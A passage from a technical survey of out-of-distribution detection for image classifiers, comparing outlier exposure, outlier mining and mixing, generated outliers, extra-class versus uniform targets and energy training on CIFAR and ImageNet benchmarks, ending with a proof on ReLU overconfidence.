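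The negatives don't seem to be the main limitation. Shen and colleagues used the same negatives in their own method, which learns one set of typical feature patterns for known images and another for negatives. It then scores an input by comparing how well each set reconstructs its features. This reduced FPR95 on ImageNet to 36.3%, with nearly the same classification accuracy as OE.

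## Which outliers to train on

Hendrycks and colleagues got nearly the same results from 50,000 web pictures as from all of Tiny Images, so later researchers looked for better outliers rather than more. Some searched large collections for confusing pictures, blended outliers with known images, or generated outliers from scratch. Others studied how few outliers a network needs.

### Searching for confusing pictures

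Most web pictures look so unlike the known classes that a network soon learns to reject them, and training on more of them helps little. *ATOM* illustrates this in two dimensions, with each known class as a round cloud of points. Random outliers mostly fall far from the clouds, so a network trained on them can draw a loose boundary that leaves a lot of empty space on the known side. Training on outliers close to the clouds pulls the boundary inwards.

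The paper's method resembles the loop that Rowley and colleagues used for faces, on a much larger scale. It puts the outliers in an extra class and chooses new ones for every epoch:

1. Draw 400,000 pictures at random from Tiny Images.
2. Run the current network on them and record the probability of the extra class.
3. Sort the pictures by that probability, so that those most easily mistaken for a known class come first.
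4. Skip a fixed share of the list, take the next 100,000 pictures, and train on them for one epoch.

The share of pictures to skip was chosen by testing on validation pictures. It was 12.5% for CIFAR-10, which leaves out the 50,000 most confusing pictures, and 50% for CIFAR-100, so that network trained on pictures easier than the median. This is odd for a method meant to find hard examples. A likely reason is that Tiny Images still contains pictures of the known classes, which would rank among the most confusing. Skipping 75% made results worse on all the datasets, so very easy outliers were also a poor choice.

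The extra computation is a pass through the network for 400,000 pictures per epoch, eight times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. *ATOM* calls this overhead relatively low because the network only scores these pictures and can process them in parallel.

On six sources of ordinary outliers, mining did better than outlier exposure (OE). With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the OE network accepted 3.66% of outliers on CIFAR-10, and the mining network accepted 1.69%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 49.21% and 32.30%. The mining network also trained on outliers altered to raise its confidence, but a version without that step, called NTOM, did about as well on ordinary outliers. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of mining, because the OE network used the uniform target and the mining network used an extra class.

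Another mining method, POEM, uses posterior sampling to look for outliers near the boundary. In Shen and colleagues' evaluation of their own method, POEM did worse than plain OE on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also got mixed results from giving difficult outliers more weight, so the case for mining is weaker than the toy picture suggests.

### Blending outliers with known images

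Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) makes harder outliers without a search. It averages a known image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and averages their training targets in the same proportion:

mixed image = m × known image + (1 − m) × outlier

mixed target = m × correct label + (1 − m) × uniform target

Training picks a new mixing proportion m between 0 and 1 for each pair of images. Suppose a bird classifier has three classes, and a mixed image is 60% heron and 40% lorry. The target splits the lorry's 40% evenly among the three classes, so "heron" gets 0.6 + 0.4/3, or 73.3%, and each of the other two birds gets 13.3%. The network therefore learns to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the known class. Roos had instead labelled his averaged digits as the null class.

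Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried averaging two images' logits instead of their pixels. They also tested an extra penalty on the distance between that average and the logits the network gives to the averaged image. This penalty requires the network to process three images per pair instead of two.

The known classes were bird species, aircraft types or butterfly species, and the test outliers were held-out classes of the same kind. The training outliers came from WebVision, a collection of about 2.4 million web images, minus its birds, aircraft and butterflies. The table shows accuracy on the known classes, followed by AUROC, when every value of m is equally likely.

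| Training | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pixels (MixOE) | 84.9%, 99.3% | 88.7%, 99.5% | 88.5%, 99.5% |
| Mixed pixels, consistency penalty | 79.6%, 99.8% | 89.2%, 99.9% | 87.6%, 99.4% |
| Mixed logits | 82.8%, 97.6% | 85.8%, 98.5% | 89.1%, 99.2% |
| Mixed logits, consistency penalty | 81.5%, 99.8% | 89.2%, 100.0% | 87.6%, 99.5% |

Mixing logits alone detected outliers less well than mixing pixels on all three datasets. With the consistency penalty, the two were almost equal, so the penalty seems to have mattered more than where the mixing happened. The penalty also lowered the MixOE bird classifier's accuracy by over 5 points. The comparison includes neither plain OE nor a network trained without outliers, so it can't show how much mixing contributes.

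Shen and colleagues also compared MixOE with plain OE on less specialised classes. The two performed about equally on CIFAR-10, but MixOE was clearly worse on ImageNet. Blending may work better for classifiers that distinguish similar species than for general ones.

### Generating outliers

A generator is useful when no suitable collection of outliers is available. VOS generates features instead of pictures. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that VOS estimates the distribution of each known class's features, then samples new feature vectors from regions where that class is unlikely. For example, if a feature averages 10 for frogs with a standard deviation of 1, an invented outlier might have a value of 14. A related method, NPOS, doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution.

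Sampling a feature vector takes far less computation than generating an image. But a sampled vector isn't computed from an image, so it can directly train only the layers after the features. The earlier layers can't learn from it to extract information they currently ignore. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, and this may have failed for a similar reason.

Dream-OOD makes photo-realistic outlier images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. These images can be used to train the whole network, but making each one requires running a large generator. Better generators might avoid the problem that Hendrycks and colleagues saw with GAN images, which barely improved detection on CIFAR-10. Even so, realistic outliers are useful only if training on them prepares the network for inputs it will receive later.

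### How few outliers are enough

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that 64 random photographs could be enough to teach a network what "everything else" looks like, rather than the thousands one might expect. Their task was simpler than those in the rest of this field, with one known class and no labels within it. For example, a network trains on dragonflies and a few unrelated photographs, then has to separate new dragonflies from 29 other ImageNet classes.

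Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues extended these experiments in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022). They needed about 256 outliers to beat the best previous method on ImageNet. This was more than in the earlier experiments, at least partly because the AUROC to beat had risen from 85.7% to 91.6%.

Both papers compare two kinds of network. One is an ordinary classifier with two classes, "known" and "outlier". The other, a hypersphere classifier, turns each image into a vector z and calculates the probability that the image is known as

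p = exp(−‖z‖²)

A vector of length 0.5 gives 78%, and one of length 2 gives 1.8%. Known images therefore have to lie near a single point, and anything far from it in any direction counts as an outlier. An ordinary classifier's known region extends without limit on one side of a boundary, which probably leads to errors when the outliers are few and unrepresentative.

The hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary classifier only with fewer than about 32 outliers on ImageNet or fewer than 8 on CIFAR-10. With more, the ordinary classifier caught up. The next table shows AUROC with the full sets of outliers. Its last column uses CLIP without any training images from the task.

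| Known class comes from | Best method without outliers | Hypersphere classifier | Ordinary classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 91.6% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Bird species | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% | 97.1% |
| Textures | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% | 90.2% |
| MNIST | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 59.0% |

The second column exaggerates the benefit of outliers on birds and textures, because Liznerski and colleagues had only one method to compare there, and it was rather weak. That method scored 64.8% on CIFAR-10, where other methods reached 94.3%.

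One detector based on CLIP compares each image with two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and "a photo of something". It needs no outlier images, but it relies on the 400 million captioned pictures CLIP was trained on, some of which may show the same objects that serve as outliers in the test. CLIP also has to recognise the class from its name, and it did little better than guessing on handwritten digits.

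Liznerski and colleagues then cut the training outliers to a single image, using an evolutionary search to find the best and worst choices for ten ImageNet classes. The best gave the hypersphere classifier an AUROC of 79.3%, about what it achieved with 32 random images. The worst left the ordinary classifier at 26.3%, far below chance. Because the search scored candidates on the test images, 79.3% estimates how much one image can help, and a developer could not expect to achieve it.

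Images with colours similar to the known class appeared more often among the worst choices of outlier than among the best. The advice to train on confusing outliers can still hold for a network with 100,000 outliers, because it has already learned the most obvious differences and can benefit from hard cases. A network with only one outlier still has to learn those differences.

Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph can teach a network so much because it contains many examples at once, from fine textures to large shapes. When they blurred the 64 training outliers, detection on ImageNet quickly got worse, which fits their explanation. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another. If all the outliers are blurred and all the known images are sharp, the network can separate them by sharpness alone and learn nothing that helps with sharp outliers.

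These small numbers don't carry over directly to a classifier with many known classes. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, using one class as the test outliers and treating all the others as known, the networks needed more training outliers to do well.

### Outliers from the wrong domain

Training on unrelated photographs also works less well when the outliers to be detected are subtle. The MVTec-AD photographs are used for finding manufacturing defects in objects such as screws, bottles and carpet, so the outliers are damaged versions of the known object. Liznerski and colleagues trained on undamaged examples, with ImageNet photographs as the outliers, and got an AUROC of about 70% with the hypersphere classifier and 66% with the ordinary one. The best existing method reached about 99%.

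Adding more photographs made little difference. A picture of a cat differs from an intact screw in almost every respect, so a network can reject it without using any detail of the thread. Liznerski and colleagues note that several leading defect-detection methods train on synthetic defects instead. Defect detection is probably the strongest case for generating outliers, because the developer knows roughly what a defect should look like but has few real examples.

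Outliers can also be scarce for text and sound. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of translation from a less widely spoken language and recordings of faulty machines, which break down too rarely to supply a varied collection. Its text detector learns mainly from known examples. Developers can add a penalty for outliers that look too similar to those examples, or set the penalty's weight to zero if they have no outliers. The penalty follows the hypersphere classifier's formula, which had worked best with very few outliers.

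### Recognising the dataset instead of the content

Training outliers usually come from a different dataset than the known images. Peng and colleagues object that the network can then learn low-level differences between the datasets and ignore what the pictures show. The datasets may differ in sharpness, colour or resizing method. A network that relies on such cues could reject a photograph of a frog because it comes from an unfamiliar source. The film-review classifier in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments similarly learned to flag reviews from IMDB.

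Peng and colleagues used tests that penalise this shortcut. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 and used Tiny ImageNet as a pool of unlabelled images, some of which belong to the ten known classes. The test images come from several datasets. An image counts as known if it shows one of the ten classes, whichever dataset it comes from, so the classifier is correct to accept a dog from Tiny ImageNet.

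On these tests, plain OE did worse than training without outliers. It accepted 50.5% of outliers at the usual threshold, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary network, and its AUROC was 88.9%, compared with 92.9%. But OE treated the entire pool as negatives, so it also taught the network to have low confidence in some real dogs and frogs. That could explain much of the drop in performance even if the network had ignored every difference between the datasets.

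Peng and colleagues' own method tries to clean the pool during training. After 30 epochs on labelled images, it computes the energy score of each one and uses these scores as a yardstick for the pool:

- A picture that scores as more familiar than 90% of the labelled images joins the known data, with the network's best guess as its label.
- A picture that scores as less familiar than 70% of the labelled images becomes a negative.
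- The network ignores all the others.

The method repeats this sorting as the network improves, then trains the network again on the final selection, which roughly doubles the amount of training. It cut the share of accepted outliers to 13.1% and raised AUROC to 97.5%. Without the uniform target in the second run, the share was 29.0%, so negatives were useful once the pool was reasonably clean. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes to confuse, the method still accepted 60.4% of outliers, compared with 80.1% for plain OE. These are Peng and colleagues' own results on a benchmark that others had designed.

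Zhang and colleagues test a related failure in OpenOOD v1.5 by adding altered pictures of known classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog, and requiring detectors to accept them. They report that this is a significant challenge for all current approaches. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) instead takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set, which should make them harder to distinguish from known images by their source.

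### Results on large benchmarks

The shared benchmarks divide outliers into near and far. In the first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near outliers differ from the known images only in content, and far outliers also differ obviously in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near, and handwritten digits and textures are far. Zhang and colleagues found this division hard to apply to ImageNet's thousand classes, so for ImageNet they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. They also found that no method was best on every dataset.

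OpenOOD v1.5 doesn't show how outlier training compares with other methods on full-size ImageNet, because it provides no training outliers for that test. Training on all of ImageNet's larger collection, an obvious source of outliers, would expose the classifier to test categories, since one of the two near test sets takes its 980 categories from that collection.

The most recent broad comparison comes from Shen and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, RecOE. RecOE compares two reconstructions of an input's features. The table shows the share of outliers accepted at the usual threshold, and AUROC for ImageNet. DivOE alters its outliers to make them harder, and VPC arranges the network's features around a fixed geometric pattern. KPCA uses no outliers and measures how poorly typical patterns of known features can reconstruct a new input's features.

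| Method | CIFAR-10, accepted | ImageNet, accepted | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OE | 13.8% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| POEM (mining) | 17.8% | 67.8% | 79.4% |
| MixOE (mixing) | 13.6% | 70.1% | 78.9% |
| DivOE | 11.7% | 60.1% | 82.0% |
| VPC | 15.1% | 56.5% | 84.7% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 36.3% | 91.1% |
| KPCA, no outliers | 31.8% | 48.6% | 87.5% |

Choosing or altering the outliers hardly improved on plain OE, and sometimes gave worse results. On ImageNet, KPCA and Mahalanobis++ beat every outlier method except RecOE, even though their underlying network was less accurate on known images than the networks trained with outliers. The evidence that RecOE beats them comes only from its inventors' tests so far.

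Suppose RecOE has learned a horizontal direction from known images and a vertical one from training outliers, and an input's feature vector is (0.6, 0.8). The known direction recovers the 0.6, leaving an error of 0.8², or 0.64. The outlier direction recovers the 0.8, leaving an error of 0.6², or 0.36. The outlier direction fits better, so the input looks like an outlier.

Its advantage depended strongly on the kind of test outlier. The next table again shows the share accepted, followed by AUROC.

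| Method | Far outliers | Near outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 27.9%, 94.8% | 71.2%, 81.5% |
| KPCA, no outliers | 29.7%, 93.8% | 67.9%, 81.3% |
| VPC | 49.8%, 87.1% | 63.3%, 82.3% |
| RecOE | 31.5%, 93.6% | 41.2%, 88.5% |

So training on outliers gave no advantage on far outliers, and RecOE improved results only on near ones. Shen and colleagues don't discuss whether their training outliers, which came from ImageNet's larger collection, share categories with the near test sets. If there is overlap, part of the gain comes from recognizing outlier categories seen in training.

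Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. It used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 other ImageNet classes as training outliers. RecOE accepted 63.6% of test outliers, compared with 69.2% for plain OE, but its AUROC was also lower, at 80.8% compared with 85.8%. Most of the large improvement disappeared. The outliers were both less varied and closer in style, so either change could be responsible.

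The results for single test sets differ even more. RecOE accepted 7.9% of iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 50.2%. ImageNet's larger collection presumably contains many similar pictures. But on textures, the test set closest to abstract patterns, RecOE accepted 55.1% and Mahalanobis++ accepted 5.7%.

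## Whether an extra class and a uniform output learn the same thing

Experiments so far have given conflicting results on which training target works better. In Dhamija and colleagues' tests, the uniform target worked better than the extra class on handwriting and worse on house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the uniform target, while van den Bergh and colleagues later found that the extra class worked better. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues calculated what each method would output if training succeeded perfectly, then trained the methods in the same way to see how much of the difference remained.

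### The ideal outputs

The calculation uses two numbers for each input. The first, p, is the probability that the input is in-distribution, given the mixture of known images and negatives used in training. If a certain kind of image appears nine times among the known images for every time it appears among the negatives, p is 0.9. The second, m, is the probability of the most likely known class, given that the input is in-distribution. If 60% of the known images of that kind are 3s and the rest are 8s, m is 0.6.

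Training with the usual penalty, −log of the probability given to the correct label, has its minimum where the network's probabilities match how often each label occurs. With an extra class, the image above has the label "extra" 10% of the time, "3" 54% of the time and "8" 36% of the time, so these are the ideal outputs. There are two natural ways to turn them into a score for accepting the input:

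- s1 = 1 − probability of the extra class = p
- s2 = highest probability of any known class = p × m

With the uniform target, a negative instead counts as 1/K of an example of every known class. The ideal network therefore divides the 1 − p evenly among the known classes. If 3 and 8 are the only two classes, the 3 gets 54% + 5% = 59% and the 8 gets 41%. The network's confidence is

s3 = p × m + (1 − p)/K = p(m − 1/K) + 1/K

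Splitting the extra class's probability equally among the known classes therefore converts an ideal extra-class network's outputs into the uniform-target outputs. This conversion can't be reversed, because many combinations of p and m produce the same 59%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an earlier method that also interpreted outlier exposure (OE) in terms of the relative probability of known and background data.

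The value of p depends on λ, the weight of the negatives in training. Doubling λ has the same effect as making negatives twice as common, and it lowers p for every input. The order of inputs under s1 stays the same, but their order under s2 and s3 can change.

### Three rankings of the same inputs

Suppose a classifier has two known classes and receives three inputs:

| Input | p | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
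|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

s1 ranks the inputs A, C, B from most to least accepted, s2 ranks them A, B, C, and s3 ranks them B, C, A. Input A could be the ambiguous digit, which is almost certainly a digit but hard to read. B is as likely to be a negative as a known image, but if it is known, its class is certain. The uniform target makes the network more confident about B than about A, so a user who rejects low-confidence inputs would reject the digit first.

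The disagreement between s2 and s3 is unusually large with two classes. With ten classes and the same values of p and m, A and B would tie at 0.55 under s3. With a hundred classes, 1/K is 0.01, so s2 and s3 rarely rank inputs differently.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also give an example in which the uniform target fails completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin shows a national design, and the other is the same everywhere. Half the training photographs show the common side, and the negatives are pictures of poker chips. The best possible answer for the common side is a probability of 1/K for each country, which is also the target for a poker chip. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to tell them apart, and s3 is 1/K for both.

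An extra class has no such difficulty, because s1 is 1 for the coin and 0 for the chip. A threshold on s2 can also separate them, since the coin gets 1/K and the chip gets 0, but it would have to be very low. With 20 countries, the common side of a real coin scores only 0.05, while an input that has a 90% chance of being a negative, but would clearly be French if it were a coin, scores about 0.1.

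### Why the best score depends on the test outliers

If the test outliers come from the same source as the training negatives, no score can beat s1, because s1 ranks inputs by how much more common they are among known images than among those outliers. Multiplying s1 by m then only adds errors, since it lowers the scores of known images that are hard to classify.

With other outliers, p measures the input against the wrong alternative. Suppose a digit classifier's negatives are all colour photographs. A handwritten letter looks much more like a digit than like a photograph, so its p may be close to 1. If the letter resembles several digits, m will be low, and s2 and s3 can still reject it. But this works only when the classifier has low confidence in its choice among the known classes, and a search for fooling images looks for inputs where that confidence is high.

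Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an extreme mismatch by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the only negatives. With an extra class, s1 separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, but its AUROC on uniform noise was only 58.3%. Switching to s2 on the same network raised this to 91.1%. None of the scores gave a usable noise filter at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. At that threshold, s1 accepted all of the noise, s2 accepted 98.5%, and the network trained with a uniform target accepted 92.0%.

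More varied negatives don't remove the dependence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that OE with Tiny ImageNet pictures improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new kinds of object, but not of MNIST digits. It concludes that the features separating known images from outliers depend on the set of outliers. OE also lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the known classes.

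### Results when the methods train alike

For their main comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues used nearly nine million OpenImages pictures as negatives, shrunk to CIFAR's size. They trained each network from scratch for 100 epochs, with the same architecture and schedule and with λ = 1. The test outliers included house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise and the other CIFAR dataset.

In the next table, "accepted" means the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. The figures are averages over five runs, except the first row, which is from a single run.

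| Training and score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accepted | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negatives, confidence | 91.85% | 53.01% | 82.13% | 67.57% |
| Uniform target, s3 | 97.25% | 15.49% | 90.24% | 35.16% |
| Extra class, s1 | 94.59% | 19.18% | 88.48% | 31.12% |
| Extra class, s2 | 97.33% | 15.96% | 90.23% | 35.54% |
| Extra class, s3 | 97.32% | 15.99% | 90.22% | 35.64% |

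With s2 or s3 as the score, the extra class and the uniform target performed almost equally well. Changing the score used with the same extra-class network made more difference than changing the training target.

On CIFAR-100, s1 had the lowest AUROC of the four results for networks trained with negatives, but it accepted the fewest outliers at the usual 95% threshold. The separate test sets explain this. s1 reached an AUROC of 97.2% on house numbers, compared with 90.5% for s2, but 61.0% on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 75.3% for s2. Almost any detector performs badly on CIFAR-10 photographs at the 95% threshold, so the house numbers had more influence on the average at that threshold.

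The score s1 may be weak on the other CIFAR dataset because both datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, so the network can learn cues that distinguish them from OpenImages but not from each other. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced OpenImages with Tiny Images as the negatives for a CIFAR-10 classifier, s1 rose from 78.0% to 94.8% on CIFAR-100 photographs, and s2 rose from 90.5% to 95.0%. They also warn that if the known images and the negatives are resized by different methods, a network can separate the two perfectly in training while learning nothing useful about other outliers.

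No method was consistently best in the paper's five tests, which covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each of two sources of negatives, plus nine broad animal classes from ImageNet. On average, the uniform target accepted 19.5% of outliers, while the extra class accepted 19.3% with s1 and 19.6% with s2. The paper recommends s2 as the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect, partly because of the coin example.

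### Learning the two tasks together

Since p only measures whether an input is known, a separate network could estimate it without learning the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried this. They also tried a shared network with K outputs for classification and one more for a yes-or-no decision on whether the image is known. Unlike an ordinary extra class, this last output isn't included in the softmax with the others.

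On CIFAR-100, two separate networks combined through s3 failed to reject 41.9% of outliers, compared with 33.1% for the shared network. Each figure comes from a single run, but learning both tasks from the same features seems to help, which may be why the extra class and the uniform target also work well.

The shared network's classification outputs were never trained on negatives. Even so, using only the confidence of those outputs, the network accepted just 33.2% of outliers on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier. The negatives had affected those outputs only by changing the features beneath them. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer on fooling images, so the features in their network could not change.

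The separate yes-or-no output can also learn from known images without class labels. With labels on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, the shared network accepted 29.7% of outliers under s2, while OE accepted 86.4%. But OE couldn't use the unlabelled nine tenths, so the comparison mostly shows the value of the extra data.

### Density estimation and uniform noise

The same calculation clarifies why models that estimate how probable an image is often make poor outlier detectors. Let f be the density of known images at some point, meaning how concentrated they are there. Uniform noise has the same density everywhere, which is 1 if every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For a network that learns to tell known images from uniform noise, with λ as the weight of the noise, the ideal output is

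p = f / (f + λ)

With λ = 1, densities of f = 3 and f = 1 give p = 0.75 and p = 0.5. A larger f always gives a larger p, so a perfect density model and a perfect classifier of "known image or static" rank all inputs identically.

Bitterwolf and colleagues regard this as further evidence against using density alone, since a network learns little about photographs of other things by learning to recognise static. The argument concerns practical training more than the ideal density model. If CIFAR-10 never contains house numbers, a perfect density model would give them a density of zero and reject them. But noise used as negatives would practically never include anything like a house number, so training on it would not correct the network's output for house numbers.

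The experiments fit this account. A network trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise had almost no training error after a few epochs and detected uniform noise perfectly. But its AUROC averaged 45.9% on seven other kinds of outlier, slightly worse than guessing. The density model PixelCNN++ also detected the noise perfectly and averaged 57.1% on the others. Although both models would ideally rank inputs the same way, the noise-trained network scored 71.2% on images of house numbers and PixelCNN++ scored 7.1%.

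One proposed improvement divides the density of known images by the density of a second set of images. In the ideal case, it ranks images as a classifier trained to separate the two sets would. Such a classifier averaged 58.8% when the second set was CIFAR-10 pictures with 10% of their pixels altered, so the choice of negatives matters even for methods that don't appear to use any.

### Energy-based training

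Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on negatives, but used their energy score (the logarithm of the softmax denominator) in place of the uniform target. Their loss adds a penalty when a known image scores below an upper threshold a, or when a negative scores above a lower threshold b. The penalty is the squared distance from the threshold.

For an input that could be either, the best compromise is

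ideal score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With a = 20 and b = 5, the inputs A, B and C from the earlier example would score 18.5, 12.5 and 15.5. This ranks them A, C, B, the same order as under s1. Energy training therefore aims for the same ranking as the probability of the extra class, without adding an output.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the network can use the differences between logits to choose a class and their overall level to indicate whether the image is known.

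Bitterwolf and colleagues' results match the pattern expected from s1. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and OpenImages as the negatives, energy reached an AUROC of 96.9% on house numbers but only 76.9% on CIFAR-100 photographs, where OE reached 90.0%. This comparison is less even than the others, because the energy network was an ordinary classifier with 10 epochs of fine-tuning.

The shared ideal doesn't guarantee equal results. *POEM* (2022) tested an energy loss and an extra class with the same method of choosing outliers, and the energy version's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 1.97 points lower. The choice of outliers had a larger effect on CIFAR-10, where changing only the mining method for the extra class lowered FPR95 from 7.21% to 2.81%. Energy fine-tuning also didn't reduce accuracy on the known classes in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where the error was 5.16% before fine-tuning,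 4.98% after energy fine-tuning and 5.32% after OE.

### Why earlier comparisons found a winner

Roady and colleagues wrote in 2019 that uniform-target losses had outperformed an extra class. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) argued the opposite, reporting that an extra class often beat more complicated methods and added no settings to the loss.

Some of this disagreement may come from comparing different scores. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024), for example, uses the highest class probability as the score for the uniform target and s1 for the extra class. This changes the target and the score together, and Bitterwolf and colleagues' results suggest that the score alone can produce a gap of several points. Different scores can't explain Dhamija and colleagues' results on Devanagari characters, however, because they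 scored the extra-class network with s2, which uses only the known-class probabilities. Their two-feature network was far from the ideal, and the way each target arranges the features probably mattered more there.

The weight of the negatives is another likely cause. On CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues varied λ and used s3 for both methods. In these single runs, the share of accepted outliers was:

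| Weight λ | Uniform target | Extra class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.25 | 46.4% | 42.1% |
| 0.5 | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 32.6% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 improved results with the uniform target by 17 points, while the uniform target and the extra class differed by less than 2 points whenever λ was at least 0.5. Palechor and colleagues gave negatives far less weight with the extra class than with the entropic loss. That difference in weight could easily produce a larger gap than the choice of target would.

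Training schedules also differ. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), on plant diseases, trains its extra-class network from general ImageNet weights but fine-tunes an existing disease classifier for OE, because adding a class disrupts the features that classifier has learned. This may be sensible in practice, but a difference between the two results could come from the training schedule as well as the target.

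Bitterwolf and colleagues' theory also allows the two methods to differ. It describes the outputs after perfect training, and they caution that a network may approach that state extremely slowly. It doesn't describe the features, which are what Van den Bergh and colleagues' magnitude collapse concerns. Also, p is undefined where neither the known images nor the negatives supply any examples, so two networks can agree on all their training data and still give different outputs for an evolved pattern unlike anything in it.

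### Replacing the uniform target with softened predictions

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that the uniform target is a mistake. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but OE trains the network to give "truck" and "cat" the same probability when shown a school bus. They call this over-softening, and propose using the network's own prediction, made less extreme, as the target.

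Dividing all the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 softens a prediction. For the toy picture with logits (4, 1, 0), T = 2 gives targets of 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. A small training step towards the uniform target narrows the gap between the first two logits by 0.89 times the step size, compared with 0.32 times for a step towards the softened target. Training also adjusts T, under a penalty that pushes the softened predictions towards uniform.

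Wan and colleagues define the margin as the average confidence on known images minus the average confidence on outliers, and derive an upper bound on it. They take the bound to show that too much softening reduces the margin. But for a given average confidence on known images, the margin is largest when every outlier gets a confidence of 1/K, which is what the uniform target trains the network to produce. Any harm from that target must therefore come through its effect on known images or unseen outliers, and the bound doesn't establish such an effect.

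The tests of the method used ResNet-18 networks on OpenOOD v1.5. The table shows the share of outliers accepted. The AOE results are for the version that trains the network and T together. OCL uses an extra class.

| Known classes and outliers | OE | OCL | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 19.8% | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 13.1% | 14.4% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 30.7% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
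| CIFAR-100, far | 54.8% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, near | 52.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, far | 35.2% | 34.3% | 33.1% |

AOE beat OE in every row, usually by 1 to 3 points. The extra class beat OE in four rows and lost in two, so neither of the older targets was consistently better.

AOE's largest gain, 8.7 points on far outliers for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, shrank to 1.3 points with a WideResNet. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which contain no information about similarities between classes. These lowered the ResNet-18 figure from 54.8% to 50.2%, over half of AOE's improvement, although results varied by several points between runs. Preserving the similarities between classes may help, but much of the gain could come from perturbing the uniform target.

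Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps less when the training outliers have little in common with any known class. If the toy picture were a fooling image, the softened target would still give the wrong class a probability of 73.6%, so training would at first preserve much of the error it is meant to remove. Wan and colleagues tested AOE only on outliers from existing datasets and did not search for images that fool the finished network.

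## Confidence far from the data and training against worst-case noise

Training on negative examples mainly affects a network's predictions on inputs that resemble those examples. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that an ordinary ReLU network assigns almost 100% confidence to some class when an input moves far enough from the training data in nearly any direction.

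Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. Each pattern applies within one region of the input space, and the number of regions is finite.

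The proof multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers:

1. The input moves outward along a straight line, from one region to the next. Each region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the input can't leave a region and return to it later.
2. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate takes the lead, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance.
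4. Softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose a network has two classes whose logits differ by 0.5 times the distance. The leading class gets a probability of 62% at distance 1, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. If every logit is divided by 2 before the softmax, the network still reaches 99.995%, but at distance 40.

The theorem requires that no two classes have logits that change at exactly the same rate for every pixel. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie for the lead. It covers convolutional layers, pooling and ResNet shortcut connections, but not the attention layers of a transformer such as ViT-B/16, which aren't piecewise linear.

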